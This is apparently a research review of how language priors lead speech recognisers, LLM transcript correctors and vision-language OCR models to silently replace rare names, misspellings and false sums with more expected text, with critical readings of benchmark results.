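When Zhou and colleagues tested the transcription of San Francisco street names, they allowed for names with several spellings, accepting "Servantes" for "Cervantes". They also estimated how the errors would affect a service that sends vehicles to the transcribed address. The resulting errors in distance were twice as large for speakers whose primary language was not English as for primary English speakers.

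To improve the results, they fine-tuned the smaller Whisper-base on synthetic speech. They first tried cloning the voices of people with foreign accents, but the speech synthesiser gave the clones American or British accents. A German speaker's clone, for example, kept the voice but lost the accent, so the synthesiser had its own prior about how English sounds. They then had it generate a sentence in another language containing the street name, such as "Estoy en Washington", and extracted the name from the audio.

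With fewer than 1,000 such clips, accuracy on real recordings rose by 60% in relative terms for multilingual speakers and by 116% for people whose primary language was not English, though the paper's abstract gives nearly 60% for the second group. The training clips contained the same street names as the test, so part of the gain may come from a higher prior for those names rather than better recognition of accents. A further experiment supports this, since accuracy rose only from 40% to 46% when Zhou and colleagues trained on other street names, although the speakers with the worst results gained more. A city can still use the method because it can get a full list of its streets.

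Speech models can transcribe the same name correctly in one utterance and wrongly in another. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley's *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) tested CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to keep fillers and invent less text, on five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. About 10% of the transcribed text was wrong. The system got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It transcribed the other instances of "Bradford" as "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile", and the town of Barnoldswick as "battles were considered". A preference for common words can't explain all four errors on "Bradford", since "Baffin" is surely the rarer name. The acoustic evidence probably varied between utterances, and the prior for "Bradford" was not strong enough to make up for it.

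Some of these errors are easy to spot, but others are plausible. When one speaker said that you can do Urdu lessons in Bradford, the system wrote "You can do it in Brazil". Harrington and colleagues found that 26.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning, made sense in context and sounded like the original. Organisations often rely on a human check to catch such errors, but in a pilot study by Harrington and a colleague, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names, although the audio was good. Reading a transcript while listening can influence what people hear. Harrington and colleagues, all three trained in phonetics, also missed errors in their first rounds of checking. Because they made their reference transcript by correcting the system's output, some errors may remain in it, and the true error rate may be higher than 10%.

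### Weak evidence and a strong prior

The dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues helps to show whether systems get names wrong because the recording is too poor to identify the name or because the prior against the name is too strong. Deepgram's gap on names was 9.7 points across all recordings and 6.4 points on messages read in a quiet room (95% interval −0.4 to 14.7). No other system's gap in the quiet room was clearly above zero either. For Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, the gap fell from 6.5 points across all recordings to under 2 in the quiet room. Most of the trouble with names therefore came from messages that the speaker whispered or read with a fan running.

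Bayes' rule predicts this when the prior is only moderately strong. Suppose a common word is 100 times more probable than a name that sounds like it. In a quiet recording, the sound might favour the name by 1,000 to 1, making the name 10 times more probable overall. Whispering removes the vibration of the vocal cords, which distinguishes "zoo" from "Sue", and might reduce that evidence to 20 to 1. The common word would then be 5 times more probable. If the speaker had said the common word, the same 20 to 1 evidence would have agreed with the prior, making that word 2,000 times more probable than the name. Poor audio therefore causes errors on rare words first, even though the prior hasn't changed.

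The study can't prove this. The quiet messages contain only 123 words from names, so a real gap of several points could go unnoticed, and the three conditions used different messages. All the recordings come from one speaker. In the whispered recordings, the speech detector that ran before Qwen3-ASR discarded about a third of the words, so some names never reached the model. The names were also ones like "Maria" and "Notion", which are much more common than "Lottia". On Yodas, where the words were truly rare, a recording could contain enough evidence to pick the word from a list of 251, but Whisper got almost half of these words wrong without the list. For such words, the prior (or the missing spelling) is the main problem.

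### Correcting a transcript without the audio

Many transcription services now use a large language model to correct the recogniser's transcript. This is a noisy-channel problem, like the post-correction of OCR output, but the model usually has only the transcript, without the recording or a table of the recogniser's typical errors. It therefore can't tell a correctly transcribed "Smyth" from a misrecognised "Smith".

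Error rates hide much of the damage because the corrector also repairs mistakes. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted the two separately. For a test text with N words,

fall in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / N

They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct its own first drafts and the output of a separate speech recogniser, with and without the audio. The table gives the share of error-free transcripts to which it added at least one error:

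| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's output, text only | Recogniser's output, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian science speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

In one medical recording, Gemini changed its correct draft "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another, the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for the patient's antifungal, oxiconazole. Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid, when it had only the text, but got the name right when it also had the audio. Yet across all the medical recordings, Gemini's text-only correction of its own drafts lowered the word error rate by 0.88 points.

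The text-only instructions were stricter, telling Gemini to leave doubtful words unchanged, which makes the damage more striking. But the counts include changes that affect only spelling conventions. The result also depends on the model, since Voxtral, an open model that rarely edits text, did not consistently do less damage with the audio. The audio could also prevent a correction. When a draft had "forxa" for the diabetes drug Forxiga, Gemini corrected it from prior knowledge without the audio but kept "forxa" with it.

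Kudryavtsev and colleagues did not count names separately, so their closest measure is the share of technical terms preserved in the synthetic Russian recordings. When Gemini corrected its own drafts from the text alone, this share fell from 69.0% to 66.1%. When it also had the audio, the share was 69.3%. The character error rate almost quadrupled without the audio, which suggests that Gemini was replacing whole words and not just fixing letters.

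Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025), in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, did measure names. On 17 hours of university lectures on animal behaviour, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 32.3% on names and 7.0% on other words. They gave its transcripts to three language models along with text from the lecture slides:

| What the language model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
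|---|---|---|---|
| All the slide text | 43.4% | 30.6% | 32.6% |
| A summary of the slides | 38.6% | 54.2% | 47.4% |
| Only similar-sounding names of the same type | 22.7% | 22.9% | 24.8% |

The figures are error rates on names. Slides contain the right spellings for about two-thirds of the names in the lectures, yet when the correction used all of the slide text or a summary of it, four of the six results were clearly worse than no correction. The error rate on other words stayed between 7.0% and 8.2%. Names make up about 1% of the words, so even the rise from 32.3% to 54.2% would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate.

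Limiting the choice to names that sound alike restores some of the missing evidence, because the corrector can no longer substitute a name that fits the sentence but sounds different. A program that replaced each name with a random similar-sounding one from the slides reached 25.3% without any language model, so most of the gain comes from the matching. The language model helps choose among the similar-sounding names. For example, the program wrote "Margaret Mit" for the anthropologist Margaret Mead, while GPT-4o mini got the name right.

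Other studies find that correction works when something constrains it. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), a DeepSeek model that corrected Chinese transcripts without extra steps lowered the share of nouns recognised correctly from 79.32% to 55.12% and raised the character error rate from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly by adding text. When the process included looking for errors first and then verifying each answer, the share of correct nouns rose to 81.05% and the character error rate fell to 4.69%. *RECOVER* (2026) reports that GPT-4o achieved a relative reduction of up to 48.9% in Whisper's errors on names and similar terms. On very noisy air traffic recordings, methods that merged several candidate transcripts added words and raised the overall error rate from 35.8% to more than 40%, but having the model select one candidate did not raise it.

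A corrector can also use the recogniser's confidence in each word. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned a Llama model on transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease. On test sentences that all or many of the speakers had read, it cut the error rate from 15.64% to 4.69%. The rate rose from 9.94% to 10.56% on individual commands and spontaneous speech, and from 10.83% to 20.01% on a separate collection of impaired speech. The model had learned the sentences that the speakers read, so it corrected those well but introduced errors elsewhere. In one example, it changed the correct "teased" to "asked". Forms of "ask" were 61 times more common than forms of "tease" in its training data.

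Hernandez and colleagues then retrained the model with a confidence score next to each word. The recogniser had given "teased" a score of 0.99, and the retrained model left it unchanged. On the separate collection, the error rate fell to 10.58%, slightly below the rate without correction. The scores protect names that the recogniser got right with high confidence. They help less when the recogniser has replaced a name with a common word, because recognisers are often overconfident, and a high score on the wrong word leads the corrector to keep it.

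## Vision-language models that rewrite the page, 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models (VLMs) transcribe page images much as speech LLMs transcribe audio. An image encoder cuts the page into small square patches and turns them into a list of vectors, called visual tokens. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) uses the term "cascaded" for the design in which a small extra layer then converts the visual tokens into the form that a language model uses for words. Other designs handle image and text in a single network from the start. Either way, the language model receives the visual tokens and an instruction such as "extract all text", and writes the transcript one token at a time, as the speller in Listen, Attend and Spell did from audio. Like a speech LLM, it carries over the prior it learned from general text.

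Transcription seems to rely on general-purpose parts of that language model. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) examined the attention heads, units that move information between positions, in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen-VL models. Transcribing a page depended on a small number of heads, which overlapped with those the models use to look up and copy text of any kind. Training the models for OCR kept most of the same heads but changed how much each contributed.

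Tesseract and Kraken, an OCR program for historical documents, are line recognisers, which read one line of text at a time with a network much smaller than a VLM's that scores the possible characters at each position. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading or Guessing?* that this constrains the length and alphabet of the output, whereas a VLM can write anything. In their tests on real scans, only the VLMs got stuck in repetition, added formatting code or drifted into another alphabet. A line recogniser can still learn which letters tend to occur together, as the CTC speech networks did, but it has no decoder that predicts the next word from the transcript so far.

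### The logic of a perturbation test

On ordinary text, a model's prior usually matches the text on the page, so accuracy tests don't show whether the model read the text or guessed it. A model that reads all seven letters of "problem" gets the same score as one that guesses the word from its first three letters.

In a perturbation test, researchers change the text so that it conflicts with the model's learned prior. They might change "problem" to "prbolem", render the page in clear type, and count only "prbolem" as correct. If the model writes "problem", it has followed its prior. The researchers know exactly what is on the page because they made it, and the unchanged page gives a baseline.

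Such a test doesn't estimate how often a model gets ordinary pages wrong, because its material is deliberately chosen not to fit the model's prior. Dialect texts, lists of surnames and pupils' essays don't fit it either.

### FaithC4

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, ran a large test of this kind at Amazon. Their benchmark, FaithC4, has 1,455 single-page documents (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean) made from web text in 9-point type. A program changed about 5% of the characters on each page by scrambling the letters inside some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), replacing letters with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), or replacing whole words with random letters ("xkpmewqi"). The Chinese pages had no scrambled version because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

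They tested eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs that developers had specialised for OCR, and two traditional programs, Tesseract and docTR. The instruction to the general-purpose models asked for all the text and did not mention errors. The table gives the word error rate on unaltered English pages and the percentage points that each kind of alteration added, for eight of the 15 systems:

| System | Type | Unaltered pages | Scrambled | Similar letters | Random letters |
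|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR VLM | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR VLM | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | 0.22% | +2.29 | +1.95 | +0.81 |
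| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

On the unaltered pages, several VLMs were more accurate than Tesseract. On the altered pages, nearly all of them lost more accuracy than the traditional programs did. The exception was Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which lost about as little as docTR.

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between types to the strength of each system's language prior, but they did not measure that strength. Gemini-3-Flash also fits this explanation poorly, since it presumably contains a far more capable language model than the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. They also report that the order from traditional programs to general-purpose VLMs holds in all three languages, but their figures support this only in English. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B made no more errors on altered pages than on unaltered ones, while Tesseract's error rate rose by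 0.32 to 0.70 points. On Korean pages with random syllables, Tesseract had the largest increase of any system (3.59 points), from a baseline error rate of 40.10%.

### How many words the models rewrote

Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on altered words by what the system had written instead. An error counts as rewriting if the output is the original word, such as "standard" for "sdanartd". They give the rewriting rate as 58.63% for olmOCR and 27.35% for Qwen3.5-4B, and describe these figures as percentages of the altered words. But the categories have no place for correct readings and still add up to 100%, so the figures appear to be percentages of the errors. Multiplying them by each system's error rate on scrambled words gives much smaller numbers:

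| System | Scrambled words misread | Misreadings that restore the original | Scrambled words rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | about 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | about 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | about 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | about 0.8% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |

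Most VLMs therefore copied more than 95% of the scrambled words exactly. A rewriting rate of 1% hardly matters for a letter with two misspellings, but it would mean hundreds of silent changes in an edition of a 500-page manuscript where every other word has an unusual spelling.

Scrambling some words on a page also caused more errors on the unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those words rose 7.3-fold, from 0.40% to 2.93%, and olmOCR's rose about ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. Tesseract's rose from 0.40% to 0.57%, and Gemini-3-Flash's from 0.35% to 0.41%. Error rates on clean pages did not reveal this problem. Qwen3.5-4B had the same 0.35% rate as Gemini-3-Flash on clean pages, but its rate on the unaltered words rose more than sixfold.

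Untouched words outnumber scrambled ones by about 13 to 1, so they account for roughly nine-tenths of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors on the scrambled pages. The added WER in the first table therefore mostly measures this spillover and only slightly measures rewriting. Lee and colleagues suspect the two share a cause, because models that rewrite more also tend to have more spillover. But they did not sort the errors on untouched words, and a model that skipped a line after an odd word would produce the same figures.

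### Inside Qwen3-VL-4B

To find out where rewriting happens, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to reply with that word. They repeated this with the word scrambled, with similar letters and with random letters. The model's language part has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, which process the input one after another. At every fourth layer and at the last one, they recorded two things:

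1. They measured how much of the model's attention went to the patches of the highlighted word when it began to write.
2. They compared the layer's output for the altered word with its output for the normal word. They did this at the last position before the model starts writing, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

The model attended more to an altered word than to the same word in its normal form, in both the early and the late layers. At layer 32, for example, attention to scrambled words was 1.93 times as high. So the model didn't fail because it ignored the word. The layer outputs for the two forms were almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. At the last layer, their similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for similar letters and 0.32 for random letters.

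The model rewrote 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the words with similar letters, but none of the random ones. Of the 20 scrambled words it rewrote, 19 were in the quarter where the last layer's output was most similar to its output for the normal word, and the other was in the next quarter. Lee and colleagues give the rate for the top quarter as 4.66%, but that appears to be a share of all the scrambled words. Within the quarter, the rate is about 19% (19 of about 102).

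They conclude that the model rewrites a word when the alteration has barely changed its internal representation. This may explain less than it seems to, because they measured the similarity at the last layer, just before the model chooses its first output token. If the model is about to write "standard" for both the original and the altered word, its last-layer outputs should be similar for that reason alone. Stronger evidence would come from measuring an earlier layer, or from changing the representation and checking whether the output changes too.

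The probe also differs from ordinary transcription. When asked about a single highlighted word, the model copied only 69.2% of scrambled words exactly, compared with about 96% when it transcribed whole pages. It sometimes answered with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "keto" instead of "health" in a listing of diet audiobooks. Lee and colleagues call this context leakage and treat it as a more extreme form of the same failure. But such unrelated answers made up 2.8% of replies when the highlighted word was normal and only 3.8 to 4.0% when it was altered, so most of them had little to do with the alterations.

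The model rewrote short scrambled words more often than long ones. It rewrote 7.6% of four-letter words, 10.0% of six-letter words, 3.2% of seven-letter words, and none of the 138 words with eight or more letters. Scrambling a long word moves more letters, which gives the model more evidence against the original. The rates are based on only 20 rewritten words, so the drop after seven letters could be partly chance.

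Larger models were not clearly more or less faithful. Lee and colleagues compared models from two Qwen families, averaging the added WER over the three kinds of alteration:

| Parameters (billions) | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.63 | not tested |
| 2 | +0.81 | +0.94 |
| 4 | +1.28 | +1.92 |
| 8 or 9 | +1.30 | +1.37 |
| 27 or 30 | +1.19 | +1.38 |

The largest models made the fewest or nearly the fewest errors on clean pages, but they weren't the most robust to altered text. The differences between sizes are also hard to trust, because scrambling added 2.04 points for Qwen3-VL-4B in this comparison and 3.31 in the main test, a larger gap than almost any between sizes in the table.

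### DeepSeek-OCR and random strings

FaithC4 leaves about 95% of each page intact. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, went further and removed the language altogether. They studied DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page into between 64 and 400 visual tokens and reconstructs the text from them. They rendered the text of 112 English pages, then replaced every word with a random string of two to ten upper- and lower-case letters. They scored the output by precision, the percentage of the text that the model got right:

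| DeepSeek-OCR mode | Normal text | Letters swapped in 10% of words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.00% | 78.11% | 19.84% |
| Small | 95.23% | 88.07% | 42.12% |
| Base | 97.93% | 93.75% | 61.70% |

PaddleOCR-v5, a pipeline that locates the text and then recognises it with a small network, fell only 4.9 points, from 94.44% to 89.53%. The models that turn a page directly into text lost between 17 and 60 points. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, for example, fell from 98.69% to 56.78%.

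Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from linguistic guesswork. So much guesswork is possible because the surrounding text makes most letters in English predictable. Shannon estimated that a letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit of information, while a letter chosen at random from an alphabet of 52 carries log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. A page of random strings therefore holds several times as much information as a page of English, but gets the same number of visual tokens. When the tokens can't hold all of a page's information, the language model can fill the gaps in English but not in random strings.

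On this account, the prior in the smallest mode mostly fills in for missing evidence. This is easier to fix than a prior that overrides evidence the model has, because more visual tokens help. DeepSeek-OCR did three times as well on random strings in its Base mode as in its Tiny mode.

Individual outputs show both faults. The model transcribed "ayreadl" as "already" and the name "Squeaker" as "Square". But it transcribed the random string "EYuoV" as "E'vuol", which isn't a word either. A low score on random strings thus shows that the model depends on familiar text, but not that it replaces unfamiliar text with familiar words.

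### Ancient Greek, Arabic and image gain

Karamolegkou and colleagues made similar tests on Ancient Greek prose and on Arabic books from the tenth to the fourteenth centuries, for which a VLM has seen much less text. They rendered the texts as pages and altered either the order of the words or the letters within them. In the most severe versions, a program shuffled all the words of a sentence, or redistributed all its letters among the words. They compared five VLMs with Kraken and Tesseract, using the median change in character error rate, in percentage points:

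| Alteration | Language | Kraken and Tesseract | Five VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Greek | −0.01 to +0.05 | +0.17 to +0.62 |
| Word order | Arabic | −0.38 to 0.00 | 0.00 to +1.65 |
| Letters | Greek | +2.79 to +6.05 | +12.61 to +42.45 |
| Letters | Arabic | +2.53 to +5.65 | +10.55 to +26.24 |

Shuffling letters hurt every VLM more than it hurt either traditional program. Shuffling words made little difference, although it also turns a text into nonsense, so the models' expectations evidently matter most at the level of spelling. Kraken's error rate also rose with shuffled letters, which fits the idea that a line recogniser learns some letter patterns too.

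Karamolegkou and colleagues concede that these figures could reflect sensitivity to unfamiliar strings instead of a pull towards real words. They therefore measured the image gain of each token that the models wrote on scanned pages:

gain(t) = log P(t | image, instruction, text so far) − log P(t | instruction, text so far)

A gain of zero means the model would have been just as likely to write the token without the page as input. The study compared two kinds of error in Greek: getting a letter right but its accent or similar mark wrong, and writing a different Greek word.

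For olmOCR, the median gain was 1.40 for wrong accents and 0.17 for wrong words, meaning the image made a typical wrong accent about four times more likely but a typical wrong word only 1.2 times more likely. Its wrong words came largely from the language model. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, with median gains of 1.30 for accents and 1.97 for words. Both differences held up in comparisons of errors on the same page, though olmOCR's was only just significant (p = 0.031). Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. In Arabic, wrong words had the lower median gain in all three models, but Karamolegkou and colleagues did not treat this as a firm result.

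A low gain on a wrong word is good evidence that the prior produced it, but a high gain doesn't rule out the prior's influence. Suppose the page says "prbolem" and the model writes "problem". Without the page, "problem" is one of thousands of words that could come next. The image of "prbolem" makes it far more probable because most of the letters match, so the gain is large. The measure therefore detects words that the model would have written anyway but misses the typical case of rewriting, in which the model replaces what is on the page with a similar, more common word.

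### Misreading or a pull towards the likely word

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that VLMs rewrite text. Perhaps they are just bad at unusual strings, in the way that a typist is slow on a page of serial numbers, and nothing draws them to the more common word. Part of the damage clearly is of this kind. Random letters have no common word nearby, yet they added up to 3.21 points to the error rates in FaithC4. When Lee and colleagues asked models to find random ten-character product codes in 150 real documents, Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 35% on a combined measure of codes found and codes correct, against 96% for a pipeline that transcribed with docTR and passed the text to a separate language model. (That gap may also reflect a difference in skill at finding the codes.)

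An overall error rate can't show whether a model is relying on its priors, since a wrong letter and a restored word can count the same. Better measurements check whether the errors match what the model would expect, or change the context while keeping the text on the page the same. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the first approach to counting in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. They showed models pictures such as a chicken with three legs and recorded a "bias rate", the percentage of answers that matched the usual number. A model that can't count would give various wrong answers, whereas one that relies on prior knowledge would answer "two".

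Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, did both for text. Their benchmark, SceneFaith, has 781 generated pictures of signs, labels and packaging. Each has a misspelled word in a scene that suggests the normal spelling, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. They sorted every output into three groups, and these are the results for six of the 15 models:

| Model | As printed | Normal spelling | Something else |
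|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1% | 19.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 47.5% | 44.4% | 8.1% |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3% | 58.5% | 9.2% |

Almost nine in ten of GPT-5.5's errors restored the normal spelling. Qwen3-VL-8B restored it as often as GPT-5.5 did but made just as many other errors, so general difficulty with reading explains much more of its errors than of GPT-5.5's. All 15 models restored some normal spellings, including Gemini 3 Flash (11.0%), which had rewritten nothing in the FaithC4 pages. A model's faithfulness on dense pages of plain type is evidently a poor guide to how faithfully it will transcribe a sign in a photograph.

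Cheng and colleagues then painted everything outside the target word grey. The word's pixels hadn't changed, but GPT-5.2 now gave the normal spelling in 11.0% of cases instead of 29.6%, and the printed one in 84.3% instead of 67.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking improved too. Poor reading of unusual strings can't account for this difference, because the word was as unusual as before. Some of the difference may come from removing clutter, so the team also placed the same 150 patches of text in two settings, one that suggested the normal word and one that suggested a code to copy exactly. The average rewriting rate was 11.2% in the first setting and 6.9% in the second.

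Several other results are consistent with the influence of a prior. Cheng and colleagues used a small language model, DistilGPT2, to estimate how much more probable the normal spelling was than the printed one. The rewriting rate was 20.5% for the fifth of the words with the smallest difference and 38.0% for the fifth with the largest. Blurring the target word raised the rate for all 15 models, as Bayes' rule predicts when the evidence weakens. But the rate was 59.8% where the misspelling swapped a lowercase "l" and an "i", compared with 37.2% for other letters of similar shape, and some of those rewrites are surely misreadings.

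In SceneFaith, the rewrite rate rose with word length, from 14.3% for words of four or five letters to 45.0% for words of ten or more. FaithC4 found the reverse. The results probably differ because SceneFaith's misspellings mostly change a letter or two, and the remaining letters of a long word point to only one original. FaithC4 scrambles nearly all the inner letters, so a long scrambled word looks much less like its original.

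Models that reason in writing before they answer did no better. At the two smaller sizes of Qwen3-VL, the "Thinking" versions restored the normal spelling 17 to 18 points more often than the plain versions, but there was no difference at the largest size. In one case, the smallest Thinking model wrote out the printed "uher" in its reasoning, questioned it and answered "usher".

### False sums

*DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, November 2026) is the benchmark that most directly answers the sceptic, and it includes newer models. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama assembled handwritten equations from people's recorded pen strokes and made some of them false by changing one digit, so that 37 × 9 = 333 became 37 × 9 = 533. They asked models to transcribe the equations and counted "repairs", in which a model wrote the true equation instead. The prior here comes from arithmetic, not from how common a word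 is.

A model might write 333 only because it sometimes takes a 5 for a 3. To allow for this, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama first measured how often each model confused each pair of digits in images with no valid arithmetic, where a triangle replaced the operator. From these rates they calculated the probability q that a misreading of a false equation would produce the true one by accident:

q = (product of C[wᵢ, tᵢ]) / (1 − product of C[wᵢ, wᵢ])

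Here wᵢ is the digit written at position i, tᵢ is the digit at that position in the true equation, and C[w, t] is the probability that the model reads w as t. The numerator is the probability that the model misreads only the changed digit and reads it as the one in the true equation. The denominator is the probability that it misreads at least one digit. Suppose a model misreads each digit 2% of the time and reads half of its misread 5s as 3. For the six digits of 37 × 9 = 533, q is 0.98⁵ × 0.01 / (1 − 0.98⁶), or about 0.08, so about eight in 100 misreadings should be accidental repairs.

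Each model read 300 false equations three times. Adding up q over its misreadings gave the expected number of repairs:

| Model | Repairs | Expected by accident | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models together | 431 | 42.2 | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 (3.7 to 15.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 (2.1 to 28.1) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 (0.8 to 7.5) |

The test that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama fixed in advance required at least twice as many repairs as expected, even at the low end of the interval. Nine of the ten open models met it, as did GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol misread too few equations for a clear result. Repairs were rare, occurring in 1.1% of Sol's readings and 8.0% of those by the most affected open model. But a teacher using these transcripts could not notice a repair, because the result is a correct sum.

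Another test placed an identical image of a handwritten digit in different surroundings. All ten open models were more likely, by 2.1 to 29.1 percentage points, to misread the digit as another one when that other digit would make the equation true. The effect was at most 4.4 points when the models were asked only for the digit at that position. When they had to give the digit and then the whole equation in a single reply, up to 13.7% of a model's replies reported the written digit correctly but then used the arithmetically correct one in the equation. In those replies, the model had enough evidence to name the digit and changed it while writing the equation.

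Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also gave the models the false equations as typed text and asked for an exact copy. No model repaired more than 0.7% of them, so language models don't automatically fix false equations when they copy. Typed text leaves almost no doubt about what is written, whereas an image always leaves some. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also stopped seven open models from attending to the numbers being added, subtracted or multiplied while the models wrote the result. All seven then replaced the written digit with the arithmetically correct one less often.

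Kawakatsu and Ishiyama consider whether the models might be combining uncertain evidence with a reasonable prior. They think this unlikely, partly because 218 of the 431 repairs involved digits that the model had read correctly three times out of three without the arithmetic. But three correct readings are weak evidence of certainty, because a model that gives a written 5 a probability of 95% will read it correctly three times in a row 86% of the time. If the arithmetic favours a 3 by 100 to 1, the model's odds of 19 to 1 for the 5 become about 5 to 1 for the 3. The same calculation turned Smyth into Smith, and a model could make it only when it writes out a full equation. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama say that they can't exclude this. In either case the output departs from what the page supports, and two human readers who did not know which equations were false never made that error on 60 of them.

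These rates are for clean renderings of single sums. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama degraded the images to look like scans, seven of the ten open models still met the criterion, one short of the eight they had required. The models made repairs less often on the degraded images, probably because they misread more digits in other ways.

### Correcting on request

VLMs may correct text without being asked, but Liang and Zhang found that they were not good at it when asked. They collected real images with spelling mistakes in English and Chinese, such as a bakery sign that told customers to use "tongues" to pick up the bread, and asked models to list each mistake and its correction. In a sample of 50 images with mistakes, people fully corrected 41, while GPT-4o, the best of the four models compared, fully corrected 16.

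On the full benchmark, GPT-4o almost never raised a false alarm, but it noticed a mistake in only 48.1% of the images that had one. Silent rewriting could explain part of this, because a model that reads a misspelled word as the normal one won't report a mistake. Liang and Zhang also told the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to transcribe the text before looking for mistakes. This raised its correction score from 33.1 to 45.0, where the score combines the share of mistakes it corrected and the share of its corrections that were right. The result suggests that an explicit transcript helps the model catch some mistakes it would otherwise miss, though the transcript may also give it more to work with. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

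Unrequested corrections are just as inconsistent. In the Uruguayan archive, Gardella and colleagues saw the same Qwen model correct the misspelling "avejas" but leave "permamentes" unchanged.

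## Archives, old spelling and names, 2023 to 2026

Perturbation tests use clean print, which a model can read with little help from its prior. Archive pages are often faded, smudged or badly photographed, and the prior can recover words that are unreadable from the letter shapes alone. But these pages also contain old spellings, rare surnames and typing errors, which the prior is most likely to wrongly change.

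### Microfilm from the Uruguayan dictatorship

The Berrutti archive has more than three million pages on microfilm, mostly typewritten reports from government agencies during the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use it to reconstruct state violence and identify victims. Gardella and colleagues tested the 175 pages that Uruguay's human rights institution has released. Because the rest of the archive is sensitive, they used only models that run locally, so commercial services such as Gemini are missing. Their 17 systems make 18 configurations, since they ran Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 both with and without written reasoning. These are the results for five of them:

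| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

The prior helps a lot on a typical page, where DocTR gets about one word in four wrong, usually by a letter or two, and Qwen gets one in twenty wrong. The mean error rates are much closer, and nine of the 14 VLM configurations have a higher mean CER than DocTR. Some VLMs skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same few tokens endlessly, often where the page had a long row of dots, though these failures are easy to notice. A model that lost about 17 of the 175 pages completely and transcribed the rest as well as the median page would have a mean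 like Qwen's.

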